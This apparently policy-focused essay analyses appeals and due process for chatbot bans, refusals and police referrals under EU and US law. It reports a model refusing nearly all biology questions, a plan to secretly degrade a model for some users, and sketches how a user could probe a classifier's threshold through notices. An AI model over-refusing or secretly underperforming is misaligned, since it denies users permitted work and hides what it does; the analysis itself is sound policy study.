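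The published opinions look better when counted by obligation than when counted by service. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) found that 79% of opinions in the second round were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative. KPMG conducts some of these audits itself. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counted 19 services with negative opinions in that round and one with a fully positive result. The counts differ because auditors judge each obligation separately, so a service can pass most of them and still fail one.

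Companies also choose their auditors. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave it negative opinions on parts of Articles 34 and 35, in part because X had not properly assessed how its content moderation affected systemic risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and then hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the European Commission was investigating. Auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had done the same in the first round. Albert points out that withholding conclusions in these cases removes independent scrutiny where it is most needed.

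There is little sign so far that repeating the risk assessments has fixed these problems. Two civil-society groups compared the first two sets and found no relevant progress, according to Arning's *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*. The 2026 reports are now appearing, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes such documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Scott and Jahangir built a searchable library to help people use them.

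Better public data may help with audits. Since February 2026, large platforms have had to publish moderation figures in a common format, broken down by type of content, country and month, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. But figures for a whole country would average the errors made on one dialect with those made on all other speech. Researchers may be able to look more closely through the DSA's data access rules. Liesenfeld's *The Legal Significance of Independent Research based on Article 40 DSA* describes these rules as a way to produce evidence about systemic risks.

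The risk and audit duties don't give a banned user a hearing or require an auditor to review her case. The process is also slow. The first risk assessments were due in August 2023, but the public did not see the first audit reports until late 2024. The systemic approach can still help her indirectly by making appeals easier to use. The European Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had committed to giving EU users of Facebook and Instagram an easily accessible complaints system. A regulator can fix a hard-to-find appeal system for everyone, which an individual appeal is poorly suited to do. The user would still have to file an appeal to get her own account back.

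## The case for leaving enforcement to the provider

Most supporters of appeals and audits want the law to require them. Opponents of such a law think the choice belongs to the provider, though many would welcome a provider that offered appeals. They argue that users agreed to the provider's terms and that the provider has free speech rights. They also fear that a legal duty would swamp reviewers with fake appeals, help people evade detection and lead chatbots to refuse more questions.

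### Contract and competition

When the novelist opened her account, she accepted terms that let the provider close it. If she dislikes how it treats her, she can use another company's chatbot or run a freely downloadable model on her own computer, where no company can ban her. Competition also lets customers decide how much review they want to pay for, since one provider could advertise human appeals and charge more than a provider that offered none. A law requiring appeals would make everyone pay for them, including people who would rather have the lower price.

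This works only if customers can compare providers, but they can rarely tell how often each one bans people by mistake. Most also don't expect to be banned, so they have little reason to check before subscribing.

A provider has some financial reason to correct mistakes about paying customers even if no rule requires it. Suppose a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each appeal, one appeal in ten reveals a mistake, and a subscriber pays $240 a year. Reviewing ten appeals would then cost $75 and recover one subscriber. This leaves out the risk of reinstating someone dangerous, but market incentives probably protect subscribers better than they protect people with free accounts, who bring in much less.

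Switching providers can also be hard for someone who can't take old conversations along, like the banned father in the No AI Lockout campaign. A law that guaranteed banned users a copy of their data would strengthen the argument from competition and would interfere with the provider less than a duty to hear appeals.

### The Texas and Florida laws

The First Amendment may protect private providers from laws that require them to give users something like due process. US courts have considered this question for social media in lawsuits over two state laws from 2021, and the leading decision is the Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024).

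Texas's House Bill 20 covers social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly active users in the United States. Its best-known part bars them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. A separate part requires a platform to notify users when it removes their posts, explain why and allow an appeal. The platform has 14 days, not counting weekends, to review the post and tell the user the result.

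Florida's Senate Bill 7072 requires a platform that removes or alters a post to give the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days and say how it became aware of the material.

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. Federal district judges blocked them in 2021, and the states appealed.

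Both appeals courts judged the duty to explain under a test from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. The government normally needs a strong justification for making anyone speak. *Zauderer* is more lenient about facts that a business must give its customers. The state could, for example, require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under the test, a disclosure rule is valid if:

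- the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial";
- the rule is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing consumers from being deceived;
- the rule does not unduly burden the business's own speech.

The third condition concerns both expense and the risk that a business will give up some of its speech to avoid the disclosure. If a platform speaks partly by choosing which posts to show, it might leave up posts it would rather remove.

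In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, found SB 7072's explanation requirement likely unconstitutional because explaining millions of decisions a day was "unduly burdensome and likely to chill platforms' protected speech". Later that year, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, decided that HB 20's notice and appeal requirements would probably survive because platforms needed only to "scale up" a process they already had. Texas required less detail than Florida, but the courts also disagreed about how much work an explanation takes.

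Texas's HB 20 has been in effect too briefly to show who was right. According to a NetChoice timeline, the Fifth Circuit lifted the injunction against the law twice in 2022, and each time a court blocked it again within three weeks.

In *Moody*, all nine justices agreed to set aside both appeals court rulings. NetChoice had asked the courts to strike down the laws as a whole, but the argument had been almost entirely about main feeds, such as Facebook's News Feed. The Supreme Court told the lower courts to identify every service the laws cover and decide whether the required explanations "unduly burden expression" on each one, but did not decide that question itself. The majority was more definite about the viewpoint rule, writing that choosing and arranging posts for a main feed is expressive activity, and that Texas may not interfere with it to get a mix of messages it prefers.

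Commentators disagree about how much *Moody* settled. Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained* read the decision to mean that *Zauderer* governs what platforms must disclose, and Just Security likewise read it as more deferential to disclosure rules than to limits on moderation. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, called the result a disappointment in *Moody v. NetChoice; NetChoice v. Paxton* (2024) because it had argued that *Zauderer* should not apply at all. But Justice Thomas pointed out that the associations had not contested the *Zauderer* test in the Florida appeal, so the question may be less settled than Protect Democracy suggested.

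Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, doubted that explaining removals would burden platforms as much as NetChoice claimed. NetChoice's main example was the billions of comments that YouTube removes each year. Alito wrote that if software finds and removes them, it was unclear why having to disclose the basis would chill YouTube's speech. Many platforms already offered notice and appeals, and the DSA required similar explanations in Europe. Alito suggested that the lower courts look at whether complying with the EU law had made platforms moderate less, which would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

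In their *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed in the Texas case, NetChoice and CCIA now argue that the *Zauderer* test applies only to commercial speech, especially misleading advertisements, and that removing a post is neither. They also argue that notices force platforms to speak, and that handling appeals over millions of removals would discourage platforms from removing anything. They compare HB 20 to a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Supreme Court struck down that law in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974).

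The comparison is weak for notices because the newspaper had to print someone else's message for its own readers, whereas a platform's notice goes privately to one user. The argument about volume is stronger because it doesn't depend on who reads the explanation.

Neither case was over at last report. CCIA (2025) asked the Texas court to determine what HB 20 covers before the two sides began exchanging evidence, and announced the same month that enforcement was still on hold. In Florida, Judge Robert Hinkle refused both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial, according to *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (Masnick, 2026). Masnick explains that the quoted phrase describes a ban on ranking posts by or about political candidates, not explaining removals or handling appeals.

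### From a public feed to a private chat

Neither state wrote its law with chatbots in mind. HB 20 covers only services whose users communicate with other users for the primary purpose of posting, which excludes an ordinary chatbot. Florida's SB 7072 has a much broader definition, which includes any "information service" that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Goldman (2024) warns that both laws' definitions reach services that look nothing like social media. But even if SB 7072 covered a chatbot, its duty to explain applies when a platform removes or alters a user's posts, and closing an account used for private chats may not count as either.

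A future law could cover chatbots explicitly, and the provider would then find it harder to challenge that law under *Moody*. The majority protected feeds because a platform combines other people's posts into an expressive product of its own, but a provider that bans the novelist isn't removing her from a collection that anyone else reads. The Supreme Court suggested that even Facebook's direct messages might differ from its feed, since passing on a message involves less editorial choice. NetChoice and CCIA left direct messaging out of the part of their Texas challenge that concerns particular services.

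Unlike a service that only passes on messages, a chatbot writes replies, which the provider could argue are its own speech. If so, a law that made the chatbot answer questions about poison would be harder to defend than one that made Facebook host a post about poison. A duty to give notice and hear an appeal requires less, because the provider still writes the rules and decides the appeal, and the chatbot can keep refusing the question after the account reopens.

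The provider could also invoke its freedom of association, its right to choose whom it deals with. That objection would be stronger against a law that forced it to keep a customer than against one that made it explain why it dropped her. Justice Thomas wants courts to consider a more intrusive rule, the old requirement that "common carriers", such as transport companies, serve everyone. Applied to chatbots, that rule could threaten the provider's power to ban people at all, which notice and appeal leave in place.

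Automation may also weaken the provider's claim. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets the tool decide what that means. Anthropic comes close to this example when it uses versions of Claude as classifiers. Masnick reports Judge Hinkle's answer, which is that the First Amendment still applies when people write the standards and algorithms help carry them out. By that reasoning, a provider that writes a detailed usage policy has a better claim than one that gives its model only the word "hateful".

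Even a provider with no editorial claim can object to being made to write the notice. *Zauderer* suits a chatbot ban fairly well, because the notice would tell a customer why a company had stopped providing a service. "We closed your account under our violence policy because of this message" is mostly factual, while "Your message was hateful" is more open to dispute. A legislature worried about the First Amendment could therefore require the notice to identify the rule and the message without requiring a moral judgment.

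### What a notice gives away

Providers also worry that explanations would teach people how to avoid detection. In *Moody*, NetChoice said it couldn't describe its members' moderation methods in detail because this would embolden "malicious actors". Justice Alito replied that many platforms already describe their methods in broad terms. Any harm from a notice depends on whether it reveals that the provider acted, which rule it applied or how it detected the breach.

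Notifying users that the provider has acted usually reveals nothing new, since a banned user finds out anyway when she tries to log in. Secrecy matters more for measures that users can't easily see, such as hidden instructions that make a chatbot's replies more guarded. Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1 and flags those above a threshold, and someone planning a poisoning can reword his question to get any score he likes. If he learns after every message whether it was flagged, he can halve the range of possible thresholds each time, narrowing it to about a thousandth of the scale after ten messages. In practice he can't control the score so precisely, but he can still reword the question until the notices stop.

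A ban makes this kind of testing much harder. About half of the poisoner's ten messages would exceed the threshold, so he would need about five new accounts to finish. A chatbot that openly refuses a question already gives him the same information without him losing an account, so a ban notice adds little.

Naming the rule also does very little to help a user who asks how to poison his business partner, because usage policies are public and he knows what the objection is. An innocent novelist may not know why he was banned, especially since some bans have nothing to do with speech.

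Quoting the flagged message in a notice can help a user evade detection. If a would-be poisoner has asked forty questions, he can see from the quotation which one to rephrase. But a novelist flagged by mistake needs that quotation more than anything else to defend herself. A provider can limit the risk by quoting only the clearest violation.

An evader benefits most from knowing how he was detected. If he learned from a notice that his message scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80, he would know that a slightly milder version would pass. He could alter an image if he learned that the provider had matched its hash, or use another payment card if he learned that the provider had linked his accounts through the first. The novelist usually doesn't need these details, because her draft chapter explains her question about poison however the provider found it.

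If the provider had wrongly linked a banned user to a stranger's account, she might need to know about the link, but the provider could tell her without saying what led to it. A notice can also say that detection was automated, as the Santa Clara Principles recommend, without giving the score. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to keep technical details out of notices, but a poor reason to tell banned users nothing. Police referrals are different because a notice could alert someone under investigation.

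### Fake accounts and the cost of appeals

NetChoice and CCIA cite a quarter in 2021 in which Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech and almost 9 million pieces of bullying content. Software could fill in and send a notice for each removal at almost no cost, but appeals would take staff time if a person had to read them.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. If the holders of one in ten had appealed and each appeal had taken 15 minutes, the reviews would have taken 285,000 hours, enough work for more than 300 full-time reviewers over six months. If only 20,000 of those appeals came from real users and the rest from people running fake accounts in bulk, six reviewers could handle the real ones. But 30 reviewers taking cases at random from the whole queue would reach fewer than 2,000 of the 20,000 real users in the same period.

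Someone with thousands of fake accounts can use a language model to write a different, plausible appeal for each. A law that gave every account the same right to a human reviewer could therefore make things worse for the people it was meant to protect.

That is a reason to limit the right, much as Skeadas and colleagues limit review before a ban to established accounts. A provider could likewise send an appeal from the novelist's two-year-old account to a person and let software reject appeals from 500 accounts opened in the same minute. The software would sometimes reject a real user, most likely a new one. Reviewers could recheck a random sample of its rejections to see how often that happens, which would take far fewer people than reading every appeal.

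### Refusing more at the outset

A duty that applies to bans gives the provider a reason to use other measures instead. NetChoice and CCIA predict that platforms would respond to HB 20 by removing less, because leaving a post up requires no explanation. A chatbot's refusal requires no explanation either. The provider might make its chatbot refuse earlier and more often so that fewer conversations led to a ban. The novelist would keep her account but get no help with her plot, and many people who were never at risk of a ban would also be refused help.

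Whether a provider would refuse more harmless questions to avoid appeals depends on how much users dislike refusals. Suppose appeals cost it $5,000 a month, and it could avoid them by refusing another 200,000 harmless questions a month. If one refusal in 1,000 loses it $20 in revenue, the refusals cost $4,000, so refusing is cheaper. If one in 500 does, they cost $8,000, so hearing the appeals is cheaper.

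The provider could also respond in ways that are better for users, such as sending a warning before a ban or checking more carefully that the ban is justified. The less an appeal costs the provider, the less reason it has to avoid appeals by refusing harmless questions. A short written appeal would therefore be less likely to backfire than a hearing like the one in *Goldberg*.

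## The case for matching the process to the consequence

On the middle view in this debate, a provider owes more process to a user it bans than to one whose question it refuses, and the most to one whose name it gives to the police. A short written appeal may be enough in one of these cases and far too little in another. The *Mathews* factors offer a way to work out how much process each case requires: what the user stands to lose, how many mistakes an extra safeguard would prevent, and what burden it would place on everyone else.

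### Four results of the same flag

In the earlier example of a reviewer paid $30 an hour, the provider spent $75 for every mistake it corrected. Human review is then worth its cost when a wrongly flagged user would otherwise lose more than about $75. If reviewers noticed only half as many mistakes, the break-even loss would be $150. This calculation leaves out the danger of reinstating a real poisoner, but it helps compare the four results.

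If the chatbot refuses the novelist's question, she loses a few minutes rephrasing it or looking in a book on forensic medicine. That loss is far less than $75, and an employee who read her chat to check the refusal would also intrude on her privacy. But telling her that the chatbot has refused, and roughly why, takes almost no effort.

A 24-hour suspension usually costs a user more than a refusal but less than $75, unless she has a deadline that day. A review that takes two days comes too late to lift the suspension. An appeal is still useful if the suspension counts towards a later ban, or if the accusation is serious. For example, someone wrongly given one of OpenAI's 24-hour suspensions over child sexual material may care more about clearing her record than about the lost day.

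If a permanent ban also removes a user's stored conversations, she could lose months of notes and drafts. That loss is well above the break-even figure, so she should be able to appeal to a person. If she has used the account for years, the provider could also reasonably have someone check the case before banning her.

No appeal can undo a police referral, so nearly all of the user's protection has to come from a person who checks the conversation before the referral is made. The user can't take part in that check, because a provider that notified users in advance would also warn those who really were about to kill someone. The public interest is also strongest here, since a life may depend on acting quickly.

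| Result | Notice | Reasons | Appeal | Human review | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused reply | At once, in the chat | The general subject, such as biology | None, but a button for reporting mistakes | A random sample of refusals | Whether a reply from a weaker model counts as a refusal |
| 24-hour suspension | At once, with the end time | The rule and the message | A short one, which software may decide | If the accusation is grave or the suspension counts towards a ban | Which accusations are grave |
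| Permanent ban with loss of stored work | At once, readable without the account | The rule, the message or pattern, and whether detection was automated | A written one, with new evidence | On appeal, and before the ban for established accounts | How much danger justifies banning first and reviewing later |
| Police referral | Afterwards, once it endangers nobody and no investigation | The same as for a ban, once notice is safe | A request to correct the provider's record | Always, before the referral | How likely and how soon the harm must be |

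Two people could accept all three *Mathews* factors and still fill in this table differently. Someone who thinks providers rarely ban established accounts by mistake would drop the check before a ban, while someone who has lost a year's work to a ban would keep it.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes graded penalties for developers who build its models into their own products. If a developer's traffic looks enough like hacking, OpenAI may cut off access to certain models for seven days, and a developer who needs access sooner can contact support. If the developer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected user, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the developer's whole organisation may lose access, and OpenAI does not mention human review or warnings in that case. If OpenAI's practice matches its wording, the penalty that affects the most people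 comes with the least process, which is the reverse of what the *Mathews* factors suggest.

### Starting a review and winning it

Research on contestability has found wide support for matching the process to the consequence, but little agreement on the details. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions from businesses, academics and others on the Australian government's proposed AI ethics principles. Submitters supported a right to contest algorithmic decisions with a "significant impact", but many asked what that meant. The Consumer Policy Research Centre asked whether the consumer, the service or someone else would decide if an impact was significant. KPMG pointed out that the impact could be on a person's reputation, finances or health.

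The submissions also differed on who should hear a challenge. Some favoured the company itself, because it can most easily reverse its own decision. The Law Council of Australia wanted private companies to try to settle disputes internally first, with an independent regulator taking those they couldn't settle. Most submissions came from academia and business, so they give little evidence of what the people affected by decisions want. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, explain that the design of the process affects how fair those people think it is, so the choice of who hears a challenge matters to them.

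In Lyons and colleagues' summary, Almada (2019) argues that an appeal comes too late to be the only safeguard. Under "contestability by design", a representative group of the people a system will affect helps design it, which should expose problems early and leave fewer decisions to contest. For example, a chatbot provider could ask crime writers, nurses and toxicologists to test a violence classifier before using its scores to ban anyone. Alfrink and colleagues (2022) turned ideas like this into a framework of five system features and six development practices. According to *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), nobody had yet validated the framework, and it lacked the guidance and examples practitioners needed to apply it.

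In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) draw the distinction most useful to a banned user, between information that is enough to start a review (the "triggering standard") and information that is enough to reverse the decision (the "overturn standard"). They think a decision is contestable if the person affected can get information that meets the triggering standard. She has to show a serious possibility of error to get a review, but she doesn't have to prove the error first.

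Suppose the provider banned the novelist for asking, "How could Martin poison his business partner without the doctor noticing?" She appeals and explains that Martin is the villain of her novel. Someone planning a real poisoning could say the same, so her explanation alone isn't enough to reopen the account. But it should be enough to start a review, because it is specific, would fully explain the message if true, and can be checked. The reviewer then finds Martin in six earlier conversations about the plot and in the draft chapter she attached, where the doctor's mistake is the turning point, and this evidence is enough to overturn the ban.

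A provider that confuses the standard for opening an appeal with the standard for granting it will make one of two mistakes. If it demands proof before opening a case, a novelist suspended for asking about poisons has to win her appeal on the web form alone. If it reinstates everyone who mentions a novel, people planning to poison someone will claim to be writing one.

The heavier the penalty, the less evidence the provider should require to start a review. The evidence required to overturn it should depend more on the harm a wrongly reinstated user could do. For example, a reviewer could reasonably want better evidence from someone who asked how to grow a dangerous pathogen than from someone who asked how to pick a lock. In a doubtful case, the reviewer could also reopen the account with a warning.

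Huang and Grote would let people test their own explanations on the system a limited number of times. The novelist could find out whether adding "in my novel" would have prevented the flag. This might work well for a rejected job application, the kind of decision they mostly discuss, but for dangerous speech it would let a poisoner learn by trial and error which wording gets through. Huang and Grote warn that people could use the answers to reconstruct a model or manipulate its decisions. They also suggest giving people a case worker to help them work out which facts about their situation matter. That carries less risk of teaching evasion, but it would probably cost much more than a 15-minute review.

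### Researchers who break the rules on purpose

An ordinary appeal is about whether the user broke a rule. That doesn't help a safety researcher who tries to get weapon instructions out of a chatbot in order to report the weakness, because the researcher did break the rule. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an exemption for good-faith research.

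They write that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research, though they withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case they describe, Midjourney, an image generator, gave no warning or justification when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether it plagiarised existing images. They found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies whose policies they examined.

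Under the proposal's legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under the technical one, it promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts, and to reinstate any it has wrongly suspended. In return, researchers stay within the agreed systems, leave other people's data alone, and report what they find promptly. They may also have to keep the details confidential, usually for 90 days.

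A company could carry out the technical half before any suspension by letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers, with each institution answering for any misuse by the people it approved. Or it could hear appeals after a suspension, with published criteria and outcomes and, ideally, independent reviewers. Longpre and colleagues sensibly insist that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith, since the research may embarrass it.

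One argument for the exemption is that it would not help malicious users, who would fail its conditions when someone investigated. This is persuasive for decisions about accounts but less so for decisions about information, because a later investigation can expose a fake researcher but can't take back instructions the chatbot has already given. Approval in advance is safer for the most dangerous subjects.

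The changes companies have adopted since then mostly concern lawsuits. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal safe harbor to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. Three months later, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had still not done the same for AI safety research.

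In January 2026, HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, and organisations can choose whether to adopt it. Those that do promise not to take legal action against researchers and to support them if others pursue claims (CyberScoop), but these promises do not restore lost accounts.

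Companies also pay for some testing. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a technique that reliably defeats its models' biological safeguards. OpenAI runs the private program in which this testing happens, so it is not the independent route that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

### Approval in advance

Many people who trigger flags are doing ordinary work in security or biology that resembles an attack. OpenAI launched an access program for security work in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The company acknowledged that its automated monitors might affect legitimate security professionals while it adjusted the monitors. Users who prove their identity and purpose beforehand get fewer refusals and so have less to appeal.

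Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and applicants need stronger evidence for tiers that cover more dangerous work. An individual can join the lowest tier, for defensive work, with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Organisations that want help with authorised attacks need evidence such as professional certifications or public research. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications within two weeks, though it says reviews are taking longer. For tests of systems such as power grids, it reviews each application with the US government.

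Approved users are still sometimes blocked by mistake. In an email that Fintable (2026) reproduces, Anthropic tells them to submit the details through a form and says a team will then review the specific block. This is more than the table above allows for a refused reply. Offering it to everyone would be far too expensive, but Anthropic can afford it for a smaller group whose identities it has already checked.

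Verification also creates a decision that can go wrong. OpenAI tells unsuccessful applicants to its security program, now called Daybreak, that its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that a technical fault in verification led it to remove access from some individual accounts. It apologized and invited the people affected to reapply, but did not promise to approve them.

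In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and still getting a message that the account might be ineligible. Support staff said they had no way to escalate the problem. One post doesn't show how often this happens, but it is consistent with OpenAI's description of what its staff can do. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days with better evidence, which is closer to an appeal.

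Approval doesn't protect users much from later suspension either. Anthropic can withdraw approval in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also allows the company to suspend access without a refund. Longpre and colleagues objected to similar wording in the safe harbors that Meta and Anthropic offered in 2024, because it left the companies as the only judges of good faith.

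Some people can't apply for advance approval. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions, although OpenAI concedes there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. The novelist has no certificate or employer to vouch for her questions about poison. Advance approval can therefore replace appeals only for people whose purpose is easy to document, and a provider that offers it still needs a procedure for everyone else.

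### Giving back the work

A provider can also reduce the harm a ban does. Anthropic now lets people with banned personal accounts log in and export their data without asking its staff, which the father in the No AI Lockout campaign said he could not do. If the novelist has her notes back, she loses much less while waiting for an appeal, which weakens the case for a human check before the ban.

Anthropic may restrict what a banned user can export, depending on the violation. That makes sense for weapon instructions. But the conversation that led to the ban may be the novelist's best evidence, since it shows who Martin is. If the provider withholds it from her, the reviewer should at least read all of it, not only the flagged message.

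If the provider rejects her appeal, she could take the case to an outside dispute body, as EU law already allows users of online platforms to do. This is worth the expense only for heavy penalties, since a 24-hour suspension, for example, would end before the outside body began its review.

### When light penalties add up

The middle view is weakest when a provider imposes many small penalties. If each 24-hour suspension costs a freelance programmer $20, one suspension is well below the $75 that would justify a human review, but four in a month cost $80. A provider that considers each one separately might never give the programmer a human reviewer. It could instead add up the penalties over, say, 90 days and base the process on the total. One review might then settle all four, because repeated flags on the same person often have the same cause.

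Refusals can add up in the same way. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the effect on independent tests. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. It refused about 35% of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Test questions aren't a sample of ordinary use, but a biologist whose questions kept being refused had lost most of the use of the product, even though she still had her account.

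Appeals against single refusals would have been a poor remedy. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the biology refusals by about 85% in its tests. Someone has to notice the total number of refusals before a provider makes a fix like that, so the random sample in the table has a practical use.

The provider also decides which penalty to use, and a tiered system gives it a reason to choose one that requires little process. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had planned to secretly make Fable 5 perform worse for users who were trying to train competing models. A user who doesn't know about a penalty can't object to it. After strong criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible.

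A provider can limit this if it defines the tiers by what happens to the user, such as how long she loses access, what work she loses and who else learns of the accusation. An indefinite "pause" would then count as a ban. The provider should disclose even light penalties unless secrecy is necessary to stop evasion, and it should let an auditor count the ones it keeps secret.

Someone other than the provider, most likely a legislature or regulator, would have to write the definitions. Those definitions couldn't fit everyone, because a day without a chatbot might only annoy one user but make another lose a contract. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court designed procedures for most cases rather than rare exceptions. A regulator could do the same, and let users who can show an unusually large loss request the process for the next tier up.

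## How appeals work on social media platforms under the Digital Services Act

Social media users in the European Union already have most of the rights that supporters of a general duty want. When a platform removes a post or closes an account, the DSA entitles the user to reasons, a free complaint to the platform and a review by an outside body. *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) describes the law as "due process regulation for companies". The law borrows from constitutional and administrative law, but also uses financial incentives, such as making a platform pay when an outside body finds against it.

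Under the DSA, users' rights vary little with the severity of the platform's action. A user whose post the platform has shown to fewer people has nearly the same rights as one who has lost an account. Some people would grade the rights by severity, with a highly structured procedure for closed accounts and a lighter one for a warning label on a post. Husovec agrees with them, but only "to a limited extent".

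The rights vary by type of service. Any hosting service, meaning one that stores information at a user's request, has to give users reasons for restrictions. Only online platforms, which also spread that information to the public, have to hear complaints and take part in outside dispute settlement. Small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, are exempt from the complaint and dispute rules unless they run a very large platform. Whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service or an online platform is a separate question.

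### From the terms to the complaint

Suppose the novelist lives in Lisbon and has promoted her books from the same social media account for six years. On 1 March she posts, "Tonight Martin finally poisons his business partner. It's in the soup." A classifier flags this as a plan to kill someone, and the platform permanently closes her account the same day.

The novelist's protection starts with the platform's terms. Article 14 of the text published by the Council of the EU (2022) requires the terms to explain in plain language what restrictions the platform can impose and how it moderates, including its use of algorithms and human review. The platform must also enforce those terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to users' fundamental rights. She could therefore argue that closing a six-year-old account over two sentences was disproportionate even if they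 broke a rule.

Article 14 still lets a platform have strict rules, and "due regard" gives it wide discretion in applying them. This matters because 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than the law, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Under Article 17, the platform must give the novelist a "clear and specific" statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction starts. It has to cover:

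- what the platform has done, for how long and, where relevant, in which countries;
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on someone's report or found the post itself;
- whether software detected the post or helped make the decision;
- the law or the term she broke, and why the platform thinks she broke it;
- how she can challenge the decision, including through an outside body or a court.

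A notice that said only "your account violated our policies" would not be enough, because the statement must be specific enough for her to use those remedies. Article 17 doesn't expressly require the platform to quote the post, but it would be hard to set out the facts without identifying the post.

The duty to give reasons doesn't apply if the platform has no electronic contact details for the user, if the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content" (in practice, spam), or if the platform is obeying an official order to act against illegal content. Article 17 also covers only reduced visibility, loss of payments, and the suspension or end of a service or account, so it doesn't cover a warning alone.

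The Act makes no exception for explanations that might help someone evade detection, but the statement of reasons need only be as precise as is "reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A platform could probably withhold a classifier's score on that basis. It couldn't secretly show the novelist's posts to fewer people, because demotion is one of the restrictions it must explain.

She then has at least six months, until 1 September, to complain to the platform free of charge. Under Article 20, she can win by showing that the post broke no rule or that her conduct did not warrant the penalty. The platform must reverse an unfounded decision "without undue delay" and give reasons for whatever it decides. A writers' association could file the complaint on her behalf.

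Article 20 requires the platform to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means. It does not clearly require a person to read the novelist's complaint. The Santa Clara Principles recommend a reviewer who took no part in the first decision, but Article 20 does not require one. The rule applies only to complaints, so software can close her account without anyone looking at it first. Article 20 also sets no fixed deadline, and the account can stay closed while she waits.

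### How often platforms reverse themselves

Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms since the DSA began to apply, according to the European Commission. The platforms reversed 30% of those decisions, or almost 50 million.

The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, for which Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, compiled the reports of the very large platforms. They fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints for which they disclosed a result, or 39.1%. The rates for individual services were far apart:

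| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram combined | 15,305,304 | about 36% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17,815,060 | Not disclosed |

The shopping services have some of the highest rates, but many of their complaints probably concern product listings, which have little to do with the novelist's problem. Without SHEIN, Google Shopping and Amazon, the overall rate falls to about 35%. Google Search creates more uncertainty. The rate for all services would be 28% if Google Search rejected every complaint and 56% if it granted every one.

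The platforms report these figures themselves and don't all count complaints the same way. YouTube's low rate doesn't show that it makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, since YouTube might receive more unfounded complaints or reject more valid ones. Some reversals also come from complaints by people who reported a post that the platform left up, and these lead the platform to remove the post rather than restore it.

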